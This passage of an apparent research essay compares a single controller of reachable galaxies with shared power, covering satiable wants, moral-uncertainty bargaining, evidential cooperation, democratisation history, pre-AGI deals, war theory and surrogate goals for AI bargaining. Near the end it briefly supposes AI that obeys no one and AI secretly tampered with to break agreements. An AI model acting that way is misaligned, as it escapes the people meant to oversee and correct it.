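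A controller whose concern grew this slowly would still not be satiable. If 80 times as much always mattered about 1.7 times as much, as in the unadjusted figures, then 10²² stars would matter about 500 times as much as one. With the adjusted figures, they would matter nearly 20,000 times as much. This extrapolates far beyond what a survey about coastlines can support, and what people will pay depends on their budgets as well as their values. But it shows that even very weak sensitivity to scale makes a large difference over 22 orders of magnitude. Only something like the flat response to the birds would make one star about as good as 10²².

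How the controller makes decisions could matter as much as their values. Each person in the bird study saw only one number, whereas shoppers in a market can compare alternatives, as Kevin Boyle, who worked on the study, points out in the foreword to the second edition. A controller who saw a plan for one flourishing galaxy beside a plan for a billion would probably choose the billion if neither required giving anything up. A controller who approved projects one at a time, and mainly wanted to feel generous, might stop after the first.

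The evidence that large numbers numb people is weaker. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) found that people valued saving lives less when more lives were at risk. But FORRT's entry of the same name, in a record of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to repeat the paper's first study, all of which found the opposite.

### What happens to the rest

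A controller whose wants can be fully satisfied might still claim every reachable galaxy, to keep out rivals or aliens, and then do nothing with them. Leaving them unused is mostly reversible, because galaxies move out of reach so slowly. A nature reserve that AI guards forever would be much harder to undo. Forethought would rather people used the resources for themselves, though an environmentalist would disagree.

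The controller could also give the galaxies away. Nobody has anything to offer a satisfied controller in return, but the controller would lose nothing they value by giving, so a friend's request or an AI's suggestion might be enough to persuade them. Most of those who asked would presumably want a lot of galaxies, for good purposes or bad.

Finally, the controller might have a weak wish for other people to flourish. If the controller has no competing use for the resources, even a weak wish can lead it to devote nearly all of them to that end.

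### Does abundance make people generous?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* explains why it might. Personal spending usually brings less and less benefit as it grows, while the value of helping others falls more slowly or not at all. Someone who became rich enough would therefore spend almost everything on others. Take a controller with this utility function:

u = ln(1 + x) + 10⁻¹²g

Here x is the number of stars the controller uses for themselves and g is the number they devote to other people's flourishing. The first star they use for themselves adds about a trillion times as much utility as a star for others. But the value of another personal star, 1/(1 + x), falls as x grows, and when x is about a trillion it reaches 10⁻¹², the value of a star for others. The controller therefore keeps about a trillion stars, roughly two Milky Ways' worth, and devotes the other 99.99999999% of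 stars to other people's flourishing.

This person is extremely selfish by ordinary standards, but the future could still be worth almost 1, even on a linear view, if their idea of flourishing is right.

The result holds only if every wish stronger than the controller's wish for flourishing can be satisfied with limited resources. Suppose the controller also wants copies of themselves and values each star's worth of copies at 10⁻¹¹, however many copies there are. They then keep about 100 billion stars for ordinary luxuries and fill all the rest with copies, leaving nothing for other people, because a star of copies is always worth ten times as much to them as a star of flourishing.

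Insatiable wants are easy to imagine. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to their own image. Ideologies can produce such wants too, as when a believer wants as much worship of one god as the universe can hold. Forethought also mentions people who want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. That want may be less of a problem under a single controller, who has no rival to outdo.

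The closest available test is how much today's billionaires give away. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth would not make people spend a much larger share on others.

The estimate is rough. Forethought starts from the $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022, and assumes that billionaires gave in proportion to their share of that group's wealth, about a quarter. Billionaires also reinvest most of their income, so giving may make up 20–50% of what they spend, and they could still give the reinvested money away later. But billionaires can already buy nearly every personal comfort. If personal wants ran out as quickly as the abundance argument assumes, more of them would probably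 be giving most of their money away by now.

### One satisfied owner or ten billion

When wants are satiable, concentrating power can increase what goes to the consensus good, because satisfying one person takes far fewer resources than satisfying 10 billion. Suppose 10 billion people all have the utility function above, without the wish for copies, and each owns a trillion of the 10²² stars. If they act separately, each keeps practically the whole trillion, and almost nothing goes to flourishing. The single controller also kept about a trillion, but that left the rest of the 10²² stars for flourishing.

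Coordination solves this problem. If everyone else matches each star a person gives, giving a star adds 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 0.01 to that person's utility, so each person keeps only 99 stars and gives away the rest. Together, the ten billion people keep slightly less than the single controller would, by about one star in a trillion.

A controller's altruistic wishes may also have diminishing returns. Suppose that

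u = √x + 0.1√g

The controller divides the stars so that one more would add equally to either term, which happens when g is 1% of x. They give away about 1% of what they own, however rich they become. The abundance argument fails here because altruistic returns diminish as fast as selfish ones. Ten billion people who coordinate would give almost everything, because with matching, each star a person gives brings ten billion stars to the consensus good.

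A hard limit on personal wants can favour the controller even over people who coordinate, as Forethought shows in an appendix. Suppose each person wants only one galaxy for themselves and values a galaxy devoted to the consensus good at less than a ten-billionth of their own. A controller with all 20 billion galaxies would keep one and give the rest to the consensus good. Ten billion owners would keep one each even if they could coordinate, leaving only half for the consensus good. If they valued a galaxy of the consensus good at just over a ten-billionth of their own, they would agree to give up their own galaxies too and would match the controller. The limit also has to be very high for this to matter. If each owner wanted only one star, together they would keep only a trillionth of the total.

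Some people may devote a fixed share of their resources to altruism, as if their selfish and altruistic sides had struck a bargain. Forethought thinks this fits how people behave today, because they rarely give much more after learning that a charity is far more effective than they had believed. In that case, neither coordination nor the distribution of power makes any difference. But a bargain could instead produce an altruistic share that grows with wealth, if the altruistic side values resources linearly and the selfish side values them logarithmically.

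The table shows how much of the total goes to the consensus good in each case, using 6% as the example of a fixed share.

| Shape of wants | Single controller | 10 billion people acting separately | 10 billion people coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic for oneself, linear for the consensus good | almost all | almost none | almost all |
| Square root for both | 1% | almost none | almost all |
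| Ceiling of one galaxy each | almost all | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed share | 6% | 6% | 6% |

In the cases Forethought checked, coordination never reduced spending on the consensus good, but spreading power sometimes did. Forethought still thinks linear wants are reasonably likely to dominate, partly through trade, but a single controller keeps the galaxies whether or not their wants are linear. So the argument that a controller would fund only their own projects is weaker than the main model suggests, and it depends on one person's psychology.

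### Who would mind an empty cosmos?

Suppose the controller makes the Milky Way a superb place to live but has no altruistic wishes beyond it and leaves every other galaxy empty. On a linear view, this future is a near-total loss, with about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the attainable value. Most people who put a limit on the value of the universe as a whole would also call it a near-total loss. On the logarithmic view, it barely counts as mostly great.

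People who think that humanity's contribution levels off at around one star system would hardly mind if the controller left the rest of the galaxy empty. Neither would people who see no loss when a possible person never exists. People who count bads separately from goods might be relieved, since an empty galaxy contains no misery. Forethought also describes a person for whom the future is about as good as it can be if their friends and family live well and nothing terrible happens elsewhere.

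These judges would also rank controllers differently. A greedy ruler might fill 94% of the reachable stars with monuments and use the other 6% as well as possible. If the monuments are worth nothing but do no harm, this future is worth 0.06 on a linear view, more than a billion times as much as the future under the contented ruler of the Milky Way.

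## Could one controller get the benefits of pluralism by choosing it?

A single controller could order anything that a society of many powerholders could agree to do with the galaxies. The controller could give everyone an equal share of the stars, guarantee freedom of religion, or support many different ways of life. So the best future open to a controller is at least as good as the best one open to a society that shares power. Someone who favours central control could argue that a sensible ruler would provide pluralism.

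People who share power accommodate one another largely because they have to, or because the others own something they want. Someone who already owns everything would get nothing in return for giving away a galaxy, so they would need some other reason to do it.

### Kindness, contentment and doubt

A benevolent controller would probably let people on Earth live as they liked, since this would take few resources and nearly everyone would ask for it. But benevolence alone doesn't settle whether the controller would share the galaxies. A controller can wish everyone well and still believe that they would all be happiest in one religion. Even a controller who wants other people to get whatever they want has to decide how to weigh their wishes. Suppose Ann values each galaxy she receives at 3 and Ben values each of his at 2, however many they already have. A controller who wants the most total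 satisfaction gives every galaxy to Ann, while one who cares about fairness, or about people running their own lives, divides them.

A controller whose wants can be fully satisfied loses nothing by giving galaxies away, but it might keep the power to take them back, because someone who owns a billion galaxies could become a rival.

Moral uncertainty is a reason to divide resources even for a controller who doesn't care what anyone else wants. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person torn between moral views could imagine them as parties in a parliament. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea. Each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates negotiate and trade votes, and the person does what they decide. Newberry and Ord want the delegates to bargain as if a lottery will settle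 each vote, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer a small party something. The person actually takes the option with the most votes, which prevents a fringe view from winning by luck. Real politicians would realize there was no lottery, but the person can assume that imaginary delegates believe in it.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, divide resources instead of votes among moral views. A view that someone thinks 60% likely gets 60% of what they own, and the views' representatives can then make deals. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a controller thinks it 60% likely that bliss matters most and 40% likely that wisdom does. On each view, a galaxy devoted to the favoured good is worth five times as much as one devoted to the other. If a share b of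 the galaxies goes to bliss, the future is worth b + 0.2(1 − b) on the bliss view and (1 − b) + 0.2b on the wisdom view.

The main rival method weights each view's verdict by its probability and maximises the total, which here is

0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8b) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8b) = 0.52 + 0.16b

This rises with b, so every galaxy is devoted to bliss. Under the bargaining method, the representatives start with a 60–40 split and keep it, because any change that helps one of them hurts the other. If a galaxy of some hybrid good, such as beings who are both blissful and wise, were worth 0.9 on both views, both representatives would switch to it.

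| Use of the galaxies | Value if the bliss view is right | Value if the wisdom view is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bliss | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 60–40 split | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| All blissful and wise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The split slightly lowers expected value but is mostly great whichever view is right. This is only because each view assigns some value to what the other favours. If each assigned none, the split would be worth 0.6 or 0.4, and would be no more likely to be mostly great than giving everything to bliss.

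Deals between the representatives matter most when their views work against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between a view that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she splits her money between fertility treatment and contraception, the effects cancel out. Both representatives would prefer malaria nets to this split, so she should spend everything on nets.

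An imaginary parliament can therefore give a single controller some of the gains from trade. But it represents only the views that the controller takes seriously, so a zealot who takes only one view seriously would get none of these gains. With three equal parties, it is also possible for two-thirds of the delegates to prefer A to B, two-thirds to prefer B to C, and two-thirds to prefer C to A. A controller who takes decisions one at a time can then end up with a series of choices that every party thinks worse than some alternative. Settling everything in one decision avoids this, but Newberry and Ord consider that impractical. (It might be less so for a controller who has superintelligent advisers and is dividing up the universe.) Newberry and Ord also admit that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

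### Cooperating with strangers who think alike

A thoroughly selfish and confident controller has none of these reasons to share, but a stranger argument might still persuade them. Suppose you and someone who thinks exactly like you sit in separate rooms, and each of you can either take $1 or have $10 sent to the other. Whatever the other person does, taking the $1 leaves you $1 richer than sending the $10 would. But the other person will almost certainly choose as you do, so you will probably end up with $1 if you take the dollar and $10 if you send the money.

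Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, recommends taking the dollar. Evidential decision theory recommends sending the money, because it judges an action by what you should expect to happen given that you have chosen it. Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Oesterheld introduced in 2017, applies the same reasoning to the whole universe. As Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, explain, it requires no physical interaction between those who cooperate. For a controller who mostly wants copies of themselves, but also cares slightly about flourishing wherever it occurs, it goes like this:

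1. The universe is probably vast or infinite, and contains huge numbers of civilisations that can never contact this one.
2. Some of the decision-makers in those civilisations face a similar choice and reason in a similar way, so what the controller decides is evidence of what they decide.
3. If the controller makes copies of themselves, the others are probably making copies of *themselves* too, which are worth nothing to the controller.
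4. If the controller chooses flourishing, the others are probably choosing it too, and the controller values all of it.

Whether this is enough depends on the numbers. Let r be how many times as much the controller values a galaxy of copies as a galaxy of flourishing. Suppose N distant decision-makers each own about as much as the controller does, and the controller's choosing flourishing raises the probability that each of them does so by c. The controller may also have exact duplicates elsewhere, whose copies are as good as the controller's own. If k is the number of duplicates, counting the controller, flourishing is the better choice when roughly

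c × N / k > r

Suppose r is five billion and there are a trillion distant decision-makers, with a correlation of only 1% and no duplicates. The left side is then ten billion, which is more than r, so the controller should choose flourishing. With ten duplicates in all, the left side falls to one billion, which is less than r, so the controller should make copies. In an infinite universe, N and k could both be infinite, so only their proportion would matter. Forethought thinks the multiplier could exceed 10³⁰, though its writers disagree about how often minds that reason alike also want the same private things.

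This argument applies even to a world dictator, because the partners live beyond the dictator's reach. It also rules out free-riding, because a controller who keeps the galaxies and hopes the others will contribute learns from that choice that the others are probably doing the same.

The case for cooperating with distant partners fails completely for a controller who accepts ordinary causal decision theory. According to *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), such a person won't cooperate with anyone they have no causal connection to, and would be foolish to, because the others wouldn't return the favour. Evidential decision theory supports this cooperation, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) adds functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory. But the controller must also care about flourishing in places they will never see, and many people may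 not. They would also have to cooperate without ever being able to check whether any partner did their part, which is a lot to ask of someone selfish.

Forethought hopes that minds with very different biologies and histories would agree on something less parochial than humans would. But these minds might agree only on things useful to any civilisation, such as survival and growth. Either way, a controller who accepted the argument would use the galaxies differently but still control them.

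### Permission and power

In 1876 a new Ottoman sultan, Abdülhamid, enacted a constitution that guaranteed personal liberty and created a parliament, but he kept the power to end this pluralism. Within a year he had banished the constitution's champion, dissolved the parliament and suspended the constitution indefinitely (Treisman 2020, *Democracy by mistake*).

A controller with obedient AI could do the same on a larger scale. A deed to a galaxy gives its owner little security if the controller's AI enforces it and the controller can change the AI's instructions. To give power away for good, the controller would have to let other people have their own AI and defences, or build an AI that enforces the division of power even against the controller. MacAskill's essay for Forethought on improving the future makes the related point that whichever company or country builds superintelligence first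 may hand power back to everyone else, but only if it chooses to.

A controller can divide the galaxies among people just by permitting it, and may be able to learn what people want in the same way. In a market, people show how much they care about something by what they give up for it, so a controller could hand out tradable claims to stars and observe the trades. People will trade honestly only if they expect the controller to honour the claims. Treisman notes that autocrats' polls mislead them because frightened people refuse to answer or hide their views. A superintelligent AI might work out people's wishes without asking, so a controller could probably recover most of this information. But bargaining also settles how much each person's wishes count, and the controller would still decide that alone.

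Independent critics, who help people improve their values, are harder to reproduce. A controller could order an AI to argue with them, and it might argue better than any human, but they could switch it off if its criticism became unbearable. Critics with power of their own can keep criticizing the controller. They can also try out their ideas in their own galaxies, where everyone can see the results.

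If the controller merely permits pluralism, nobody is protected against the controller's own errors. If there were a 5% chance each century that the controller turned against pluralism, pluralism would have only about an 8% chance of lasting 5,000 years. Giving resources away irrevocably would remove that danger, but the controller couldn't then stop a new owner from filling a galaxy with miserable digital minds. A careful controller might give nearly everything away subject to a few rules, such as a ban on cruelty, enforced by an AI that nobody can alter. This would lock in the rules, including any mistakes in them.

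### Rulers who let go

History offers some evidence on how often rulers give up power they could have kept. Treisman examined every democratisation between 1800 and 2015 under eight definitions of the term. He dropped 46 of the 316 episodes because they matched no identifiable reform, leaving 270. Using more than 2,000 sources, he judged whether the ruler had chosen reform deliberately, been unable to prevent it, or made a mistake that helped bring it about. A mistake here is an action that served the ruler's aims less well, in expectation, than another feasible one.

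Averaged across the eight definitions, 74% of democratisations followed a mistake, 23% were deliberate and 3% were unavoidable. Depending on the definition, the deliberate share ranged from 14% to 31%, and the share that followed a mistake from 67% to 85%. These mistakes include Pinochet calling a referendum in Chile that he was certain he would win, Galtieri invading the Falklands because he thought Britain wouldn't fight, and Gorbachev introducing reforms that he meant to strengthen the Soviet system. *Democracy by Mistake*, an Asterisk essay about the research, gives Ecuador in the 1930s as one example of unavoidable change, because mass protests during the Depression forced out a president who had won by fraud.

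These figures weaken the case for expecting a controller to share power voluntarily. Nearly all the mistakes mattered because other people could take advantage of them. In 19–30% of cases, for instance, the ruler had needlessly alienated the army or security services. A controller with an army of obedient AIs could lose a war or a referendum and still stay in power. Rulers also made many of the deliberate choices under pressure that such a controller wouldn't feel, from deadlocked opponents, foreign governments or the threat of revolution.

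More encouragingly, in 7–12% of democratisations the old elite had chosen a leader who turned out to be a reformer, or too weak to resist reform. Franco picked Juan Carlos to preserve the Spanish dictatorship, and Juan Carlos helped to dismantle it. Treisman counts this as Franco's mistake, but Juan Carlos chose to reform, so the case should count as deliberate when predicting what a person in control will do. Adding every case of this kind would raise the deliberate share from 23% to about 31%. But even Juan Carlos had a self-interested reason to reform, because he thought the monarchy would survive only if Spain modernised its politics.

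Treisman studied only cases in which democratisation happened, which leaves out the many rulers who held on until they died, so neither percentage is the chance that a ruler will give up power. The classifications also rest on his own judgement of what rulers could have done instead, although a research assistant who recoded 14 cases from the same sources agreed on all 12 that Treisman had attributed to mistakes.

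In a separate article, Treisman finds that reformist autocrats tend either to democratise or to lose power fairly quickly, so long-serving autocrats are rarely reformers. They also become less active after their first year. A controller who gives power away will probably do so early.

### Deals made before anyone has won

Other people could try to bind the winner while nobody knows who it will be. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a case in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a lead so decisive that they could take everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both governments care about the logarithm of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. To each of them, the gamble is as good as a certain

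√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units

An agreement to split the resources equally would guarantee each of them 5,000, fifty times as much.

The room for a deal shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. A side with a 90% chance of winning would still accept about 3,980 units, but one with a 99% chance would insist on at least 9,120, leaving the other at most 880. The gain also depends on the parties disliking risk, so these deals appeal least to the leaders who most want the whole universe. A leader who values each additional unit equally would judge the gamble to be worth its average, 5,000.5 units, and would turn down the equal split.

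The winner would also have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches, much as inspections and satellites supported the nuclear arms treaties. They could also have AI systems enforce the terms, even against the country that built them, or jointly build an impartial force to do it. Under any of these arrangements, one side might still secretly develop the technology it needs to break away, or tamper with its AI in ways the other can't detect. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal would hold but is more hopeful than not.

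Smaller countries have a similar chance to bargain early. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* proposes that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to the most advanced AI later. They have this leverage only while the United States needs their help. MacAskill would rather a coalition of democracies built superintelligence together. He told Wiblin that even five countries would be unlikely to all turn authoritarian, and that each would want the AI's founding rules to forbid helping anyone stage a coup in any of the others.

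Individuals could make early deals too. Suppose Ava would be far more motivated to do good if moral realism were true, while Ben's motives don't depend on it. Ben could agree to pay Ava if an AI they both trust concludes that realism is true, and Ava could agree to pay Ben if the AI concludes that it is false. If there is a correct moral view, deals like this would tend to move resources towards people who act on it. However, courts might not enforce them, because common law generally doesn't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't yet exist, such as a future agreement to distribute stars.

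The main objection to all these deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became immensely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their future claim, and letting a later AI cancel deals that were plainly unwise when people made them.

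Agreements could also expire after a fixed period, as Thomas Jefferson thought every law should after 19 years. This works well if the parties are still roughly equal when the agreement expires. But if one has become much more powerful, the others would have to renegotiate with nothing to offer.

A reader of the forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposed that the United States and China avoid the enforcement problem by building one superintelligence together and directing it towards "the good", instead of dividing resources between two powers that might cheat. With only one AI, neither side could outgrow the other. But nobody would hold power independently of it, so any pluralism would depend on what the two governments had agreed to build into it.

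## Do threats and conflict among many powers favour a single controller?

People who share power can trade with one another, but they can also fight, race for territory and threaten what others care about. A single controller has nobody to fight. This may be the best argument for putting one actor in charge, because it doesn't require the controller to be wise or generous.

The argument predates the recent work on great futures. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A world government would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A single controller would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, or a machine that enforced a few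 rules and otherwise left people alone. All could solve coordination problems that independent powers may never solve.

The strongest version of the argument is that those problems never go away. If independent powers have even a 0.1% chance each year of fighting a war that ends civilisation, civilisation has less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000 years, whereas a single controller only has to become secure once. On this reasoning, a mediocre future under one ruler could be better than a far more promising future that is almost certain to end in ruin.

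### Why rational powers fight

War costs both sides something, so both should prefer a settlement that gives the same result without the fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning everything. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so any split that gives both sides more than $30 is better for both. More generally, suppose state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B the shares c_A and c_B of what is at stake. Both then prefer peace if A's share is between

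p − c_A and p + c_B

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. One is that they have private information about their own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by boasting, because they had no reason to believe it, or by revealing its plans, because that would have made the plans less likely to work. If both sides in the $100 dispute are certain of winning, each expects $80 from war and no split can satisfy both. A lead in AI may be even easier to hide than a good army, since much of it is software.

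The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a deal. Suppose two sides are evenly matched today, but one has faster-improving AI and will have a 90% chance of winning next year. Fighting now is worth $30 to the declining side. Next year it would expect to lose $10 by fighting, so it would have to accept almost any terms. The rising side could offer it a permanent $40 and both would gain, but nothing would make the rising side keep its word. In Fearon's account, the declining power fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack.

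Large advantages from striking first cause a similar problem. If whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning, attacking is worth $60 to each side, and they can't divide $100 so that both get $60. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace altogether, but thinks they leave less room for a settlement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post that applies his theory, concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. *The Causes of War*, a university lecture, adds the cost of keeping the peace. If each side had to spend $25 on weapons to deter the other, an equal split would leave each with $25, which is less than it could expect from a war that ended the arms race.

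A controller with no rivals would remove all these causes of war, but how much this would help depends on when the wars would happen. On a linear view, a war that wiped out a thousand star systems would destroy only about 10⁻¹⁹ of the attainable value. The most worrying wars would end civilisation before it has spread, or put a terrible ruler in charge of everything. Both are most likely while everyone still lives around one star, which is also when anyone seeking sole control would have to fight for it.

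### Racing for the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models what happens if nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars and whoever lands first keeps them. Some colonies put everything into launching more probes, while others stop to build something lasting and fall behind. Eventually, only descendants of the fastest colonies remain at the frontier. Each frontier colony launches many probes, but on average only one survives to settle another star. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind want to catch up rather than settle down, because they have inherited the frontier's preferences.

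A government that wanted to prevent this would have to act early. As Hanson explained in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a rapidly growing home region can overtake and punish anyone who breaks away, but once its growth slows, it can no longer reach the fastest colonists with threats or rewards. Hanson imagines a central government that lasts a million years and keeps all colonists' personalities nearly the same. In *Biting Evolution Bullets*, he says stopping the wildfire may be worth the risk of totalitarianism, but he is "far from sure". He sees at least a 5% chance that the scenario's assumptions apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants.

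The race may waste less than the wildfire image suggests, because a patient civilisation can expand as fast as any rival and wait to build what it values until there is nothing left to claim. The instructions for building it later would add almost nothing to a probe's load. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. The expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, so such a tiny handicap would never grow large enough to be decisive. Probes can also compare many copies of their instructions and correct errors, which would stop their goals from drifting towards speed for its own sake.

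The race would still waste some resources. If it consumed 20% of all reachable resources, an otherwise perfect future would be worth 0.8 on a linear view, which is still mostly great. A larger loss could come from who gets the rest. If two equally fast civilisations split the galaxies, and one would use its share perfectly while the other would produce nothing of value, the future would be worth about 0.5. But giving all the galaxies to one of them at random would have the same expected value. A single controller therefore saves only the resources the race would have consumed, unless there is reason to expect the better civilisation to win.

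### Threats

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat threats as a serious danger to the deals on which they base most of their optimism. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources for something he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice, which he wouldn't think after an ordinary trade.

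People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied the problem closely. There is little public writing about it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

Threats that someone does carry out could do far more damage. Let f be the share of all resources used to carry them out, and suppose that each unit used this way does k times as much harm as the best use does good. If everyone uses the remaining resources perfectly, the future is worth

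v = (1 − f) − kf

on a linear view. If f is 1% and k is 1, the future is worth 0.98, so the threats hardly matter. But if k is 100, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. That is slightly worse than extinction, even though 99% of all resources went to the best possible use. For the future to be mostly great when k is 100, f has to be below about 0.5%. The ratio k could be high because suffering matters more than happiness, or because a given amount of resources can produce more misery than joy.

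MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how likely a mostly-great future is under different moral views if people trade freely. In the middle column of the table, they assume that people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

| Moral view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit; bads are subtracted from goods and weigh about the same | Likely | Likely |
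| Value has an upper limit; bads are subtracted from goods but weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit; goods and bads count separately | Unlikely, and probably worth zero or less | Likely |
| Value is linear in resources; bads weigh about the same as goods | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other people's aims are compatible | Unlikely unless other people's aims are compatible |
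| Value is linear in resources; bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Unlikely unless other people's aims are compatible |

Preventing threats makes the most difference on the views in the second and third rows. A modest society can also come close to the best possible future on those views, so the case for a decent but unambitious controller who keeps everyone else from making threats is strongest there. On a linear view where bads weigh no more than goods, that controller might save 2% of the future's value by preventing threats but lose nearly all of it by leaving the galaxies empty.

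Where bads weigh heavily, the comparison between a single controller and shared power depends on unknown numbers. With k at 100, a controller who did nothing good or bad with the galaxies would leave the future worth about 0, slightly better than the −0.01 under shared power in the example. If the share used to carry out threats were 0.1% instead of 1%, the future under shared power would be worth about 0.9. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that preventing threats is worth a great deal of effort and sacrifice. That conclusion is easier to defend than any particular guess about how common threats would be.

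### Can many people hold powerful AI?

Herd and cousin_it disagree about what absolute power does to a ruler, and also about whether a world with many powers is survivable. Herd accepts that spreading today's AI widely probably makes the world safer, but he worries about later systems that can invent weapons and build still better AI. He compares giving these to everyone with handing out guns that can turn into nuclear weapons. Past balances of power lasted partly because no technology let one side create entirely new kinds of power so quickly. If each new generation of AI brings new ways to attack, whoever is most willing to strike first might win everything.

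cousin_it replies that defences improve with the same technology. If one person's AI helps to create a disease, other people's AIs can help to cure it, and bigger weapons are easier for a government to detect. Being able to threaten the whole world is therefore a moving target. cousin_it is more afraid of a few rival overlords, because those who spent the least on ordinary people would have the most left for competing.

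One of their readers objected that this is a bet on defence winning every time. Suppose there are twenty independent kinds of attack, and defence has a 95% chance of beating each. The chance that it beats all twenty is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This is a good objection, although an attack that defenders can't stop might still fall far short of ending civilisation. cousin_it allows that someone might discover an unstoppable weapon, but considers that much less certain than the harm from overlords.

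Preventing people from building such weapons would require monitoring. Herd expects that computers and factories will become smaller and more scattered, some of them in space, until only near-total surveillance would be enough. Whoever ran it would have the concentrated power that sharing AI was meant to avoid. He also describes a possible alternative, in which encryption divides control of the monitoring among many people, and AIs that anyone can check answer specific security questions without revealing anything else. A reader suggested, not very seriously, putting the AI's servers on the Moon, where it would be hard to tamper with them in secret. Anyone could use the AI, within limits set democratically.

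Herd, the debate's main defender of concentrating power, prefers it partly because AI might not obey anyone, a danger that grows as more groups race to build it. He writes that he would be undecided between concentrating power and spreading AI if badly misaligned systems were not a concern. He also thinks a small group that cooperates well is probably safer than one person, because averaging its members' wishes would remove most of the risk of horrible values.

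### Making conflict less harmful

Advanced AI could make promises far more reliable, which would help with Fearon's commitment problem but could also make conflict worse. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each irreversibly commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource. If both do so before either can see the other's commitment, they are stuck with demands that add up to 120%.

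The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which gives the fuller version of CLR's plan, defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change in how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In an invented example, a fight over 100 units would leave each AI with 10. Their owners could agree in advance that whenever the AIs would have fought, each takes 30 units and the remaining 40 go unused. The AIs could still make the same demands and clash just as often, but each clash would waste 40 units instead of 80. Neither side has to give up bargaining power or agree on what is fair.

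A surrogate goal applies this idea to threats. Someone gives their AI an extra goal that doesn't matter to them, such as never being sprayed with a water pistol, and the AI treats threats against that goal exactly as seriously as threats against what they really value. If people then direct their threats at the extra goal, carrying out a threat does no real harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016. In the earlier example, where 1% of resources went to carrying out threats and k was 100, surrogate goals that worked perfectly would raise the value of the future from −0.01 to 0.99.

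They would not stop extortion, however, because the AI would still give in as often as before. The other side must also believe that the AI really cares about the extra goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) emphasises this need for credibility, and notes that surrogate goals don't harm the other party, unlike a commitment never to give in. Others may be easier to convince if they can inspect the AI. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies bargaining between AIs that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings.

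DiGiovanni warns that people may not adopt these methods, since humans or AIs could lock in incompatible commitments first. The methods also do little against someone who wants to cause harm for its own sake. But where they work, they preserve the gains from trade.

### One police force, many aims

People with different values can share decisions about the future even if one body controls all the weapons, although they need some agreement about what to forbid. Citizens of a liberal democracy follow different religions and spend their money as they please under one government with one army. Bostrom similarly says that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals.

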